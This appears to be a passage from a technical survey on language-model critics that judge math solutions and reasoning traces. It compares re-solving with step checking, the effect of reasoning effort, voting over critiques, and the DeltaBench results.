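Rewarding only the solution made the judge worse, so practice at solving doesn't automatically carry over to judging. Adding the solving reward to the picking reward added 3 points, about half the gain from the picking reward alone. Sun and colleagues ran the original model with an ordinary judging prompt, so the first row doesn't show the effect of the solve-first prompt without training.

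### Giving the critic the answer

If a reasoning-trained critic does better mainly because it finds the answer more often, its lead over a chat model should shrink when both are given the answer. Sun and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses to problems from MATH and two multiple-choice sets, MMLU-Pro (college-level knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Two of their comparisons are between a Qwen2.5 chat model and an R1-Distill reasoning model of the same size. Figures are percentages averaged over the three sets.

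| Critic | Kind | Problems solved | Right response picked | Right response picked, with the answer given | Solved problems misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | chat | 50.3 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 37.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 69.6 | 64.2 | 82.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | chat | 64.5 | 66.7 | 94.5 | 29.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 81.5 | 79.4 | 94.4 | 16.0 |

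At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model led by 12.7 points without the answer, and that lead disappeared when the answer was given. At 7 billion, giving the answer reduced the average lead from 4.2 points to 0.3, but the results varied by dataset. With the answer, the 7B reasoning model was 6.5 points ahead on MMLU-Pro and 3.7 points behind on MATH, while the 32B gaps were less than a point on all three sets.

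This is the most direct evidence that a reasoning-trained critic's lead comes from knowing the answer, but it has an important weakness. Only one of the two responses ends in the right answer, so a critic that has the answer can compare it with the two final lines without checking any steps. A difference in skill at checking steps would therefore disappear from the scores along with a difference in solving. The test shows that the answer can replace whatever the reasoning provided, but not that the reasoning provided it by solving the problem.

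The published figures can also be split by whether each 32B model could solve the problem. With the three sets weighted equally, the chat model picked the right response on 72% of the problems it could solve and 57% of those it could not. The reasoning model scored 85% and 56%. Guessing would give 50%.

If the reasoning model had solved more problems than the chat model but judged solutions to solved and unsolved problems with the same accuracy as the chat model, it would have scored about 69%, rather than the 79.4% it actually scored. Solving more problems explains about 3 to 5 points of the 13-point gain, depending on the order of the calculation. The rest comes from better judgement on problems that the model can solve.

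That remainder could still come from re-solving. A chat model that can solve a problem may judge a solution without solving the problem first, as happened with the point (8, 2), while a reasoning-trained model usually works things out at length. The results on unsolved problems also suggest re-solving. If reasoning training had taught the model to check steps without knowing the answer, it should have done better on those problems too, and it did not. However, the reasoning model solved 81.5% of the problems, so the ones it left unsolved are probably harder than the chat model's.

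### Solving and judging the same problems

Early comparisons of solving and judging gave mixed results. *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of difficult response pairs, tested the same models on solving the problems and on judging the pairs. Overall accuracy was similar, but the models were better at judging than solving in mathematics and worse in code. These were chat models, and judging had the advantage that a guess between two responses is right half the time.

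Zhou and colleagues compared solving and judging across levels of difficulty, which allows a sharper test. The equations for answer matching give its balanced accuracy from p, the critic's chance of solving the problem, and m, the chance that two wrong answers coincide:

balanced accuracy = [p + 1 − (1 − p)m] / 2

This is (1 + p)/2 if the two never share a wrong answer (m = 0) and p if they always do (m = 1). A critic that relies on answer matching should therefore never score much below its own success rate at solving. The table compares this range with approximate results from Zhou and colleagues for mathematics, where "hard" means 20–30% of the 15 models' attempts succeed and "medium" means 40–50%. The Qwen3 model ran with long reasoning off.

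| Problems | Critic | Problems solved (%) | Balanced accuracy from answer matching (%) | Balanced accuracy observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Qwen2.5-72B | 40 | 40–70 | 70 |
| Hard | Qwen3-32B | 60 | 60–80 | 70 |
| Medium | a weaker model | 50 | 50–75 | 70 |
| Medium | Qwen3-32B | 80 | 80–90 | 75 |

Qwen3-32B solved 50% more hard problems than Qwen2.5-72B but judged solutions to them no better. Answer matching, where a model solves the problem itself and compares answers, could explain this only if Qwen2.5-72B almost never shared a wrong answer with the generator. Qwen2.5-72B would then have caught nearly every wrong answer, but it missed 83% of Qwen3-32B's. On medium problems, Qwen3-32B judged less accurately than it would have by answer matching, even in the worst case.

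Answer matching also doesn't explain the results on easy problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest ones, so answer matching would give both a balanced accuracy near 100%, but their actual scores differed by about 10 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some critics can solve a problem and still miss a subtle mistake in a strong generator's solution.

Answer matching implies that as problems get harder, critics should pass fewer correct solutions and catch somewhat fewer errors. Critics did pass fewer correct solutions, but only the two Qwen3 critics that used long reasoning caught fewer errors. That would make sense if long reasoning leads critics to solve the problems themselves more often, although individual steps are also easier to test on easy problems.

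Answer matching fits the behavior of weak critics least well. A critic that relies on it and solves few problems should reject most correct solutions, but the weak critics on Hard2Verify accepted nearly every step. A critic that can't write the proof has no proof of its own to compare with the solution, and the weak ones seem to accept the argument by default.

### Proofs the critic could not write itself

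Pandit and colleagues had the three generators in Hard2Verify judge their own solutions. On all but a few problems, the generators judged a larger share of steps correctly (the verification rate) than they had written correctly (the solve rate).

A critic that accepted every step would have two equal rates, so the size of the lead matters more than whether there is one. Over the whole benchmark, the published rates imply that GPT-5 judged 88% of the steps correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84% and Claude Sonnet 4 75%. Accepting every step would get 58% right. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct misses nine errors in ten but still judged 61% of the steps correctly, slightly more than accepting them all would.

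Claude Sonnet 4 offers better evidence that a critic can judge proofs it can't write. Only 4 of the 72 solutions it wrote were fully correct. Its scores as a critic of all 200 solutions imply that it accepted 41 of the 42 sound ones and rejected 93 of the 158 flawed ones. A critic that had to write a full proof before accepting a solution would have accepted far fewer.

There are two reasons for caution. Of the 158 flawed solutions, 68 were Claude's own, and their errors were the easiest to catch. Claude may also have known the answer or the main idea of a proof without being able to write every step to the annotators' standard.

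### What reasoning training changes

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models as solvers and critics on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured how much a critic helps by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and the critic accepts 90% of its right solutions and 30% of its wrong ones, about 82% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of about 22 points.

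Lu and colleagues found that better solvers were generally more accurate critics, but were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in the same family. Models accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were worded more like their own. Re-solving could explain this, because similar models tend to reach the same wrong answer, but a critic might also find familiar reasoning convincing. The study compared the solutions' wording but not their final answers, so its data can't separate the two explanations.

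They then compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and, for Qwen3, to reason at length. Solving accuracy rose by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families became better at judging solutions from other families, and Qwen3 improved more. But both also became more likely to accept their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work.

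We would expect this pattern if Qwen3 judged solutions mostly by solving the problems again. Solving more problems would help it judge other models' solutions, but it would repeat its own mistakes when checking its own. Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains from self-checking. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appear in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in only 1–2% of those by the Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models, so Qwen3 may have already caught the errors it can catch.

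The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning training, because the starting models also lacked instruction tuning. Lu and colleagues also limited outputs to 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a readable verdict, which probably removed some of the reasoning models' longest attempts on the hardest problems.

The value of re-solving also depends on the task. Checking a finished Sudoku grid is quick, while filling it in can take a long search. Judging an answer to a factual science question takes much the same knowledge as answering it. Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on knowledge questions, so measuring re-solving's share of the gain on science questions would probably overstate its share in mathematics.

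Training experiments give some evidence that judging involves more than solving. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to solve problems with models trained only to judge their own solutions. Training in judging improved solving about as much as training in solving did, but training in solving did not bring a similar improvement in judging, even on the same task. If judging were only solving followed by a comparison, better solvers should have become better judges to a similar degree.

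The newest models also differ widely in how often they notice a flaw, even when they solve about equally well. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports tests of 14 models on 25 hard engineering problems and on 30 versions made impossible by a planted flaw. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the sound problems and rejected 28 of the flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7. Among the five models that solved 13 to 19 problems, rejections ranged from 3 to 28.

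The models' objections were usually accurate. Of 279 rejections by 13 of the models, 275 identified the planted flaw. The flaws were in the questions, not in solutions, and a model may find one only because its attempt to solve the problem fails. Even so, a model's solving score does not reliably predict whether it will report a flaw.

### The missing estimate and how to get it

No published study reliably estimates how much of a reasoning-trained critic's advantage comes from re-solving. The closest figure comes from the 32B models tested by Sun and colleagues, where giving the models the answer removed the reasoning-trained critic's whole lead. That result applies to choosing between a right and a wrong answer. It can't be extended to finding the first error in a solution, and least of all to flawed solutions with right answers, where o1-mini must have checked some steps to score as it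 did on Omni-MATH.

An experiment on ProcessBench could supply the estimate. It would use one model with long reasoning on and off, with the same number of attempts in each case, since the number of attempts alone changed QwQ-32B-Preview's score by 22 points. The critic would judge every solution with and without the reference answer. If G is the number of points that reasoning adds without the answer and H is the number it adds with the answer, the share of the gain that knowing the answer can replace is

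share = 1 − H/G

If reasoning adds 20 points without the reference answer and 8 points with it, re-solving would account for 60% of the gain. The calculation should treat flawed solutions with wrong answers separately from those with right answers, because the reference answer exposes only the wrong ones. Omni-MATH has 500 flawed solutions with wrong answers and 259 with right answers, so each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points. Differences between conditions would be less noisy, because the same solutions appear in all of them.

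A critic given only the final answer may still re-solve the problem to get intermediate values, so the experiment would need a third condition that provides a full worked solution. A fourth condition could remove the question from the end of the problem and leave only the given facts. The critic could still check whether each step follows from those facts, but it would not be told what to solve for. Critics can often guess the question from the solution, so this would make re-solving harder without ruling it out.

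## How much reasoning to allow the critic

Users can set roughly how much most reasoning-trained models write before answering. On Hard2Verify, that choice changed one critic's score by 13 points. The full-effort scores reported earlier therefore cover only one setting per critic, usually the most expensive.

### Setting a reasoning budget

Many models have effort levels, such as low, medium and high, that set roughly how long the model reasons but not an exact number of tokens. The same name means different things for different models, as *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes. Two critics set to "high" may therefore write very different amounts, so the token count or the price is a better guide to the real budget. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had five models grade olympiad proofs, each at its strongest setting.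 For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that was the default, because both set their own reasoning length. Grayzel paid $28.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to grade 200 proofs at high effort and $7.07 at its default setting.

A token limit stops a critic at a fixed length, so one that is still reasoning then gives no verdict. Pandit and colleagues allowed each critic 32,000 tokens per answer. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted R1-Distill models to judge olympiad-level solutions, between 13% and 21% of the outputs from the 7B and 14B versions had no usable verdict, partly because some reached their token limit. For the 1.5B version, the share was more than half.

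The score then depends on how the researchers count the missing verdicts. Suppose a critic runs out of tokens on 20% of solutions, and is right on 80% of both the flawed and the sound solutions it finishes judging. The table shows its scores under four counting rules.

| Rule for an unfinished verdict | Accuracy on flawed cases (%) | Accuracy on sound cases (%) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 64 | 64 | 64 |
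| Give half credit | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Treat it as "no error found" | 64 | 84 | 73 |
| Leave the case out | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The critic's judgement is the same in every row. Because higher effort produces longer critiques, a fixed token limit can make a critic seem to get worse with effort when its critiques are only being cut off. Grayzel reran the calls that failed, which were under 2% of the total and included some that had reached a 32,000-token limit. Rerunning replaces the missing results, but it slightly favours critiques that happen to be short.

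Another remedy is to force a verdict. Khalifa and colleagues let ThinkPRM, their trained critic, write up to 8,192 tokens, then add the question "Is the solution correct?" and compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no". This always produces a verdict, but a critic that has not yet reached the flawed step will probably answer "yes" because it has found nothing wrong so far.

A researcher can also make the critic keep reasoning after it has finished, which is called forced continuation or budget forcing. Khalifa and colleagues ran up to four rounds, starting the later ones with "Let me double check", "Let's verify again" and "Did I miss something?" They varied the phrase because the model repeated its previous round if the phrase stayed the same. A phrase like "Did I miss something?" also suggests that there is something to find, so it may make the critic reject more solutions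 without checking them better.

### From low to high effort on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues ran three models on the step-level task at low, medium and high effort. The table shows the results for low and high effort. GPT-5's low-effort score is calculated from the reported relative gain of 12.3%, and the last column is an estimate explained below.

| Critic | Balanced F1, low effort | Balanced F1, high effort | Flawed steps caught, high effort (%) | Flawed steps caught, low effort (%, estimated) |
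|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.69 | 70.93 | 57.3 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.46 | 74.64 | 61.7 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | about 76.4 | 85.83 | 78.7 | 64 |

Reasoning effort mattered more than size for the two gpt-oss models. At low effort they scored less than 2 points apart, although the larger has about six times as many parameters. The smaller model at high effort beat the larger one at low effort by more than 9 points. GPT-5 gained fewer points from more effort than either, but even at low effort it scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120B at high effort.

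A higher balanced F1 could mean that the critic caught more errors, accepted more sound steps, or gained enough on one rate to outweigh a loss on the other. Pandit and colleagues report the two rates only at the highest effort. Still, the balanced F1 (F) and the acceptance rate (A) together determine the error-detection rate (D):

D = F × A / (2A − F)

For gpt-oss-20B at low effort, F is 59.69. The detection rate D would be 42.5% if the model accepted all sound steps, and 46% if it accepted 85% of them. At high effort D was 57.3%, so it rose by at least 11 points unless the low-effort model rejected an unusual number of sound steps. A higher acceptance rate could explain the whole gain only if the model accepted just 62% of sound steps at low effort, and no prompted critic in the main results accepted fewer than 84%. The estimates in the table assume that the acceptance rate did not change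 with effort.

The extra reasoning therefore almost certainly helped the model catch more errors, but the scores do not show whether it also led the model to reject more sound steps. The acceptance rate of gpt-oss-20B was 93% at high effort. At low effort it could have been 90% or 98% without changing the estimate of D by more than about a point.

That uncertainty matters to anyone who needs to keep most good solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) proposes a goal called one-sided verification, in which the critic should reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting no more than a small, fixed share of the valid ones. Suppose that with more reasoning effort, a critic catches 60% of errors instead of 45% but accepts 88% of sound solutions instead of 95%. Its balanced F1 rises from 61 to 71, but a user who can lose at most 10% of sound solutions would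 have to keep the lower setting, because the higher one rejects 12%.

### Several short critiques or one long one

A user can also use more compute by running a short critique several times and combining the verdicts. Pandit and colleagues drew 32 low-effort answers for each solution from gpt-oss-20B, took random groups of 4 to 16, and labelled each step by majority vote. This scored about the same as a single low-effort answer and well below the same model at high effort. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking is inherently sequential, since each step has to follow the one before, so spending longer on each step helps more than making many rushed judgements.

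A simpler explanation is how majority voting works. A vote flags a step only if more than half of the samples flag it, and a low-effort sample catches only about 44% of the flawed steps. If every flawed step had the same 44% chance of being flagged, a vote of five samples would catch 39% of them and a vote of fifteen would catch 32%, so voting would make the critic worse. In practice, different samples mostly catch the same errors, so a vote gives almost the same labels as a single sample, as Pandit and colleagues found. This would happen whether or not checking is sequential.

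Zheng and colleagues' greedy and eight-vote runs on ProcessBench provide a further test. Voting raised the average score of 13 of the 16 open chat models and lowered it for the other three, based on averages calculated from the group scores. The table shows the Omni-MATH results for four of the models, with the greedy result first in each cell and the voting result second.

| Critic | Accuracy on flawed cases (%) | Accuracy on sound cases (%) | Balanced F1 |
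|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 29.5 → 55.7 | 41.9 → 68.0 | 34.6 → 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 33.7 → 36.6 | 88.4 → 90.9 | 48.8 → 52.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 29.5 → 30.7 | 39.0 → 61.8 | 33.6 → 41.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 20.9 → 11.2 | 50.2 → 91.7 | 29.6 → 20.0 |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct behaved as expected from the arithmetic. It rarely located an error in the greedy run, and the vote halved its detection rate while nearly doubling its acceptance rate. The vote removed its scattered false alarms but also many of its correct objections, so voting only makes such a critic more lenient.

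QwQ-32B-Preview, the only reasoning-trained model of the four, gained on both rates. Missing verdicts, one of the explanations suggested earlier, can account for only part of that gain. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the model for the first wrong step, 17–18% of its outputs on the two olympiad-level groups were unusable. If unusable outputs were the only problem, a single run on Omni-MATH should have scored about 51, not 34.6. Pandit and colleagues' short critiques probably had few missing verdicts, so there were fewer for a vote to fix.

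Khalifa and colleagues compared independent critiques with forced continuation at equal token budgets, using ThinkPRM to choose among several solutions to the same problem. Two or four independent critiques did about as well as two or four rounds of forced continuation, and sometimes slightly better. Four critiques did about as well as eight. They averaged the critiques' probabilities instead of counting verdicts, so one strongly negative critique could lower a solution's score even if most were favorable. However, these results come from choosing among solutions, which can be done well without finding the exact error.

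In one long critique, an early error can also affect later judgments. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had judged a step incorrect, it became more likely to judge later steps incorrect too, which they call step label interference. On Hard2Verify, where every step built on a mistake counts as wrong, this helps when the first objection is right. But a false alarm can lead the critic to misjudge several steps instead of one. Independent critiques would be less likely to share the same false alarm.

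Short critiques can also find errors that a majority vote misses, as when Barkallah and colleagues accepted any objection from eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, also varied the instructions. They used Claude Code, a coding agent, to search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120B find the errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs. The 12 resulting prompts together caught all but a few of the errors, while the strictest one alone caught 108. They tuned the prompts on those same proofs, so the figures are optimistic, but they show that the model can recognise nearly all of the errors under one prompt or another.

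Some of these prompts rejected up to 37% of sound proofs, so rejecting a proof on any single objection would reject too many of them. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for a balanced set of prompts. The resulting critic calls the model 12 times, five times with the same general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof only if at least eight calls approve it. On ProofBench, a set of olympiad-level proofs graded by experts, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, and the model both accepted fewer flawed proofs and rejected fewer sound ones.

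These results weaken the claim that checking needs one long chain of reasoning. Taking a majority vote over short critiques from the same prompt adds little when the critic keeps missing the same errors. Varying the prompt, or rejecting a solution when only a minority of critiques object, catches some of those errors. A single long critique is still simpler to set up, because it needs no rule for combining verdicts and no labelled proofs to tune one.

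### Where more reasoning stops helping

Performance shows no sign of peaking across Hard2Verify's three effort levels, but longer critiques eventually do harm. Khalifa and colleagues forced ThinkPRM, and the same base model before training, to continue reasoning about 200 Omni-MATH solutions. The untrained critic got worse after about 16,000 tokens. ThinkPRM made better use of the extra length and scored 15 points more than a scorer that outputs only numbers. With 200 solutions, differences of a few points between lengths could be chance. The results also combine accuracy on correct and flawed solutions into one score, so they don't show whether the untrained critic began to miss errors or to object to correct solutions.

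One critique that Khalifa and colleagues print shows how a right judgement can come undone. The problem asks for the value of

1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …))))

If we call the value x, then x = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/x). Multiplying both sides by 1 + 2/x gives x + 2 = 2 + 2/x, so x² = 2 and x = √2. The critic, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, derived x + 2 = 2 + 2/x correctly and saw that step 6 of the solution had extra terms on the right. It was right to object, because at x = √2 the left side of the solution's equation is 3.41 and the right side is 4.83.

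The critic concluded that the solution was flawed from step 6 onwards, which completed its task. It then went back to solving the problem and made a mistake in a numerical check, getting 2.414 instead of 1.414. Because this disagreed with √2, it reconsidered its own equation, tried a new substitution, arrived at √2 again, and repeated the process without ever giving a verdict. A token limit just after its objection to step 6 would have produced a better result.

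Long critiques are often wrong, but length need not be the cause. The same model's correct critiques were usually under 3,000 tokens, while many of its wrong ones reached 7,000 or 8,000. Difficult cases make a critic both write more and err more, so longer critiques would be wrong more often even if the extra length did no harm. Many of the long critiques may also have run out of room, since their length is just below the 8,192-token limit that Khalifa and colleagues set for ThinkPRM. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in problem solving, where wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning and accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

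Changing the budget on a fixed set of questions avoids this confusion. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter R1 model solving graduate-level science questions. Accuracy rose from 41.4% at 2,000 tokens to 55.6% at 10,000, then fell to 53.1% at 16,000. For every wrong answer it corrected, the model abandoned 0.28 right answers at 2,000 tokens and 2.84 at 16,000. A critic could show the same reversal, as the one with the continued fraction did, but its accuracy may peak at a different length.

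For some strong critics in 2026, more reasoning soon stops improving accuracy. Naik and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low and high effort on three sets of olympiad-level proofs, asking for a verdict on each whole proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort had the best average balanced accuracy, 87.7%. At higher effort, three runs on the same proof agreed more often. This consistency is useful, but the runs can agree on a wrong verdict, and voting adds less when they already agree.

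A bad prompt also hurt critics at high reasoning effort. One of Naik and colleagues' three prompts asks for a strict step-by-step evaluation, and it made the models reject many correct proofs. GPT-5.2 at high effort lost the most, 27.3 points of balanced accuracy. Rejecting correct proofs is the opposite of the leniency that weak critics showed on Hard2Verify.

Grayzel gave the critic a reference solution, which should reduce the need to solve the problem again. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision on 84.0% of the 200 proofs at both its default setting and high effort, although high effort cost four times as much. Its F1 score on the same decisions fell slightly, from 0.771 to 0.761, so some verdicts must have changed even though the total number of agreements did not. Effort made a large difference for gpt-oss-120B, however, so extra reasoning can still help a critic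 that has a reference solution. Gemini may already reason as much as it needs to at its default setting.

Grayzel ran the less expensive models four times on the same proofs, and each model's agreement typically varied by about 2 points between runs. A difference of 1 or 2 points between effort levels, measured once on 200 proofs, may therefore be noise, and a single run can also hide a real effect that small.

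Outside mathematics, the effect of more reasoning depends on the task. The gpt-oss models, which gained 11 and 13 points on Hard2Verify, got worse with more effort in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), where they estimated how well a set of software tests covers what it should. The average error of gpt-oss-120B rose from 14.0 at low effort to 15.8 at high effort, and gpt-oss-20B also became much less reliable. GPT-5 gained about 1.5 points from high effort on the same task. Extra reasoning may have helped the gpt-oss models with proofs but not with coverage because finding a flawed step means searching for something specific, while rating coverage requires an overall estimate.

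Performance does not always rise steadily with reasoning effort. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.4's agreement (kappa) rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 at low effort, then barely changed at higher settings. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano fell from about 0.75 with no reasoning to 0.70 at low effort, and recovered only at medium effort. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of ambiguous pointing words such as "this" or "here", balanced accuracy fell when Gemini 3 Pro went from low to high effort and when Claude Opus 4.6 went from high to its maximum. Testing only the lowest and highest settings would miss these dips and peaks.

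### Whether harder problems need a larger budget

Critics seem to benefit more from a larger reasoning budget on harder problems, although most of the evidence is indirect. Using eight votes improved QwQ-32B-Preview's score by 17 points on grade-school problems and 27 on Omni-MATH. When Khalifa and colleagues used ThinkPRM to choose among solutions, it outperformed the numbers-only scorer mainly on the harder problems, and they suggest giving the critic more compute on difficult cases.

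Solving shows a similar pattern. On one benchmark in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, GPT-5.6-luna scored 64.0% with no reasoning, 88.9% at high effort and 90.0% at "xhigh", the next setting up. On another, it started at 39.3% and was still improving at the last increase in effort, from 62.9% to 70.8%. The confidence intervals on the second benchmark are about 10 points either way, so the true gain from that last increase might be smaller.

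The Qwen3 results of Zhou and colleagues suggest the opposite, since long reasoning helped mainly on easier problems. Both patterns could hold if, as suggested earlier, reasoning helps most on problems within the critic's ability. On problems far beyond that, a longer critique may only give the critic more chances to make a mistake. None of these studies varied both reasoning effort and problem difficulty for a critic that has to name the first wrong step, so the best reasoning budget for a given difficulty still has to be found by trial.

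## Critiquing the long traces of reasoning-trained models

The solutions in ProcessBench and Hard2Verify are finished texts. Before writing such a solution, a reasoning-trained model produces a reasoning trace, which contains all of its working, including abandoned attempts. Developers also want critics for traces, because they often train small models on traces from larger ones. Wang and colleagues list filtering such training data among the uses of a good critic.

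*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, February 2025) was an early test of critics on traces. It found that reasoning-trained critics did no better than chat models. o1-mini, which had beaten GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench, scored 11 points below it on the paper's benchmark, DeltaBench.

### Why a trace is harder to check

Traces are long, and much of the text adds nothing. Those in DeltaBench average 4,418 tokens, and the longest has 13,246. Human annotators found 27% of the reasoning redundant and 67.8% of the reflections useless, where reflections are passages in which a model goes back over its own work. A critic has to work out which results the model still relies on and which it has dropped.

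Traces also contain mistakes that the model later corrects. Here is a short invented trace for the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 4 nor 5:

- Step 0: There are 25 multiples of 4 and 20 multiples of 5.
- Step 1: So 25 + 20 = 45 numbers are divisible by 4 or 5.
- Step 2: That leaves 100 − 45 = 55.
- Step 3: Wait, I counted the multiples of 20 twice. There are 5 of them, so it should be 45 − 5 = 40.
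- Step 4: The answer is 100 − 40 = 60.

The trace's answer is right, but step 1 contains an error, so a critic should return 1 on the first-error task. A user who rejects every solution with an error would then discard a trace whose final argument is sound.

The same trace also gets different step labels depending on the method. The table shows four ways to label it.

| Method | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
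|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | right | wrong | no label | no label | no label |
| Treat everything after the first error as wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Allow for corrections | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Sample completions from a model that corrects itself | right | right | right | right | right |

The last row is the problem reported in *Athena*, where completions from a reasoning-trained model made more than 98% of steps look correct. The third row follows two rules from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind DeepCritic). Under error propagation, a step that builds on a mistake without fixing it is wrong. Under error cessation, a step that fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is right.

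Expressions of doubt in a model's trace do not always lead to a correction. In one trace that Yang and colleagues print, a chord AB cuts off an arc of 120°, the point C lies on that arc, and the model has to find the area of triangle ABC. It first gives the angle at C as 60°, then writes "Wait, no", reworks the step and arrives at 60° again. The correct angle is 120°, because C lies on the smaller arc. A critic that takes "wait" as a sign of a correction would be misled here. Checking the final answer would not expose the error either, because both angles give an area of 3√2/4 with the other lengths in the problem.

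Finally, a trace has no natural steps. The usual method is to split the text at blank lines, but models put blank lines almost anywhere, so this produces many fragments, some of which make no claim that could be wrong. Larger units can contain both a mistake and its correction. If steps 1 to 3 of the invented trace form one section, for example, annotators need a rule for whether that section counts as wrong.

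### How DeltaBench works

He and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write traces for questions from public test sets. They checked about 16,100 results automatically, by comparing answers, running code or asking a language model, and about 65% passed. They chose the traces for human annotation from the failures, so nearly every trace in the benchmark should contain an error.

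The final set has 1,236 traces. Of these, 562 are for mathematics, 373 for programming, 154 for physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 for general reasoning, such as logic puzzles.

They split each trace at blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. They further divided any section with more than 50 pieces. A trace has 16 sections on average, compared with five to nine steps for a solution in ProcessBench.

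The annotators, who had master's or doctoral degrees in the relevant subjects, recorded whether each section started a new approach, helped reach the answer or contained an error, and whether any reflection in it was right. For each error, they noted the first faulty piece and wrote an explanation and a correction. Three people annotated each trace, two more reviewed it and a group of five made spot checks. The cost was about $15 a trace.

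Critics must list every wrong section of a trace. They are scored by ordinary F1, calculated for each trace and then averaged, whereas ProcessBench uses a balanced F1. If sections 4 and 9 are wrong and the critic flags 4, 5 and 6, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F1 is 0.4. If it flags nothing, its F1 for that trace is 0.

When testing step scorers, He and colleagues counted a section as wrong if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average across the whole benchmark. They did not trust the thresholds that worked on ProcessBench because the texts differ so much.

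### Results for critics and step scorers

The table compares scores on DeltaBench with scores on ProcessBench, where available. The two columns use different measures, so only the order of the models is comparable. The ProcessBench scores for the R1-Distill models come from Phan and colleagues, who scored all the solutions together, while the other ProcessBench scores are averages over the four groups of problems.

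| Critic | Kind | ProcessBench, balanced F1 | DeltaBench, F1 | DeltaBench, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | chat | – | 40.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | chat | – | 37.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 61.9 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chat | – | 27.3 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | chat | 49.3 | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | chat | 52.2 | 24.7 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | – | 28.4 | 24.2 |
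| o1-preview | reasoning | – | 27.0 | 22.2 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 87.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | reasoning | 77.3 | 16.3 | 13.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | reasoning | 73.1 | 12.6 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | step scorer | 73.5 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step scorer | 78.3 | 26.4 | 24.2 |

No critic did well. GPT-4-turbo, the best, found 57% of the wrong sections, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were actually wrong. Critics were generally best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting badly chosen strategies. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors.

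The comparison between critics and step scorers depends heavily on the threshold. When He and colleagues also tried a cut-off at the lowest 5% of scores, the F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose from 29.2 to 46.5, above every critic in the table. They regard this as an overestimate because the cut-off forces the scorer to flag a fixed share of sections. On a measure that needs no threshold, the section the 7B scorer rated lowest was wrong in about half of the traces. The scorer may therefore be more useful for ranking sections than its F1 suggests.

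### Why o1-mini lost its lead

The two R1-Distill models in the table scored more than 20 points higher on ProcessBench than the Qwen2.5 chat models of the same size, but at least 10 points lower on DeltaBench. Something about DeltaBench removed their advantage as critics. DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which share a base model, scored within about a point of each other.

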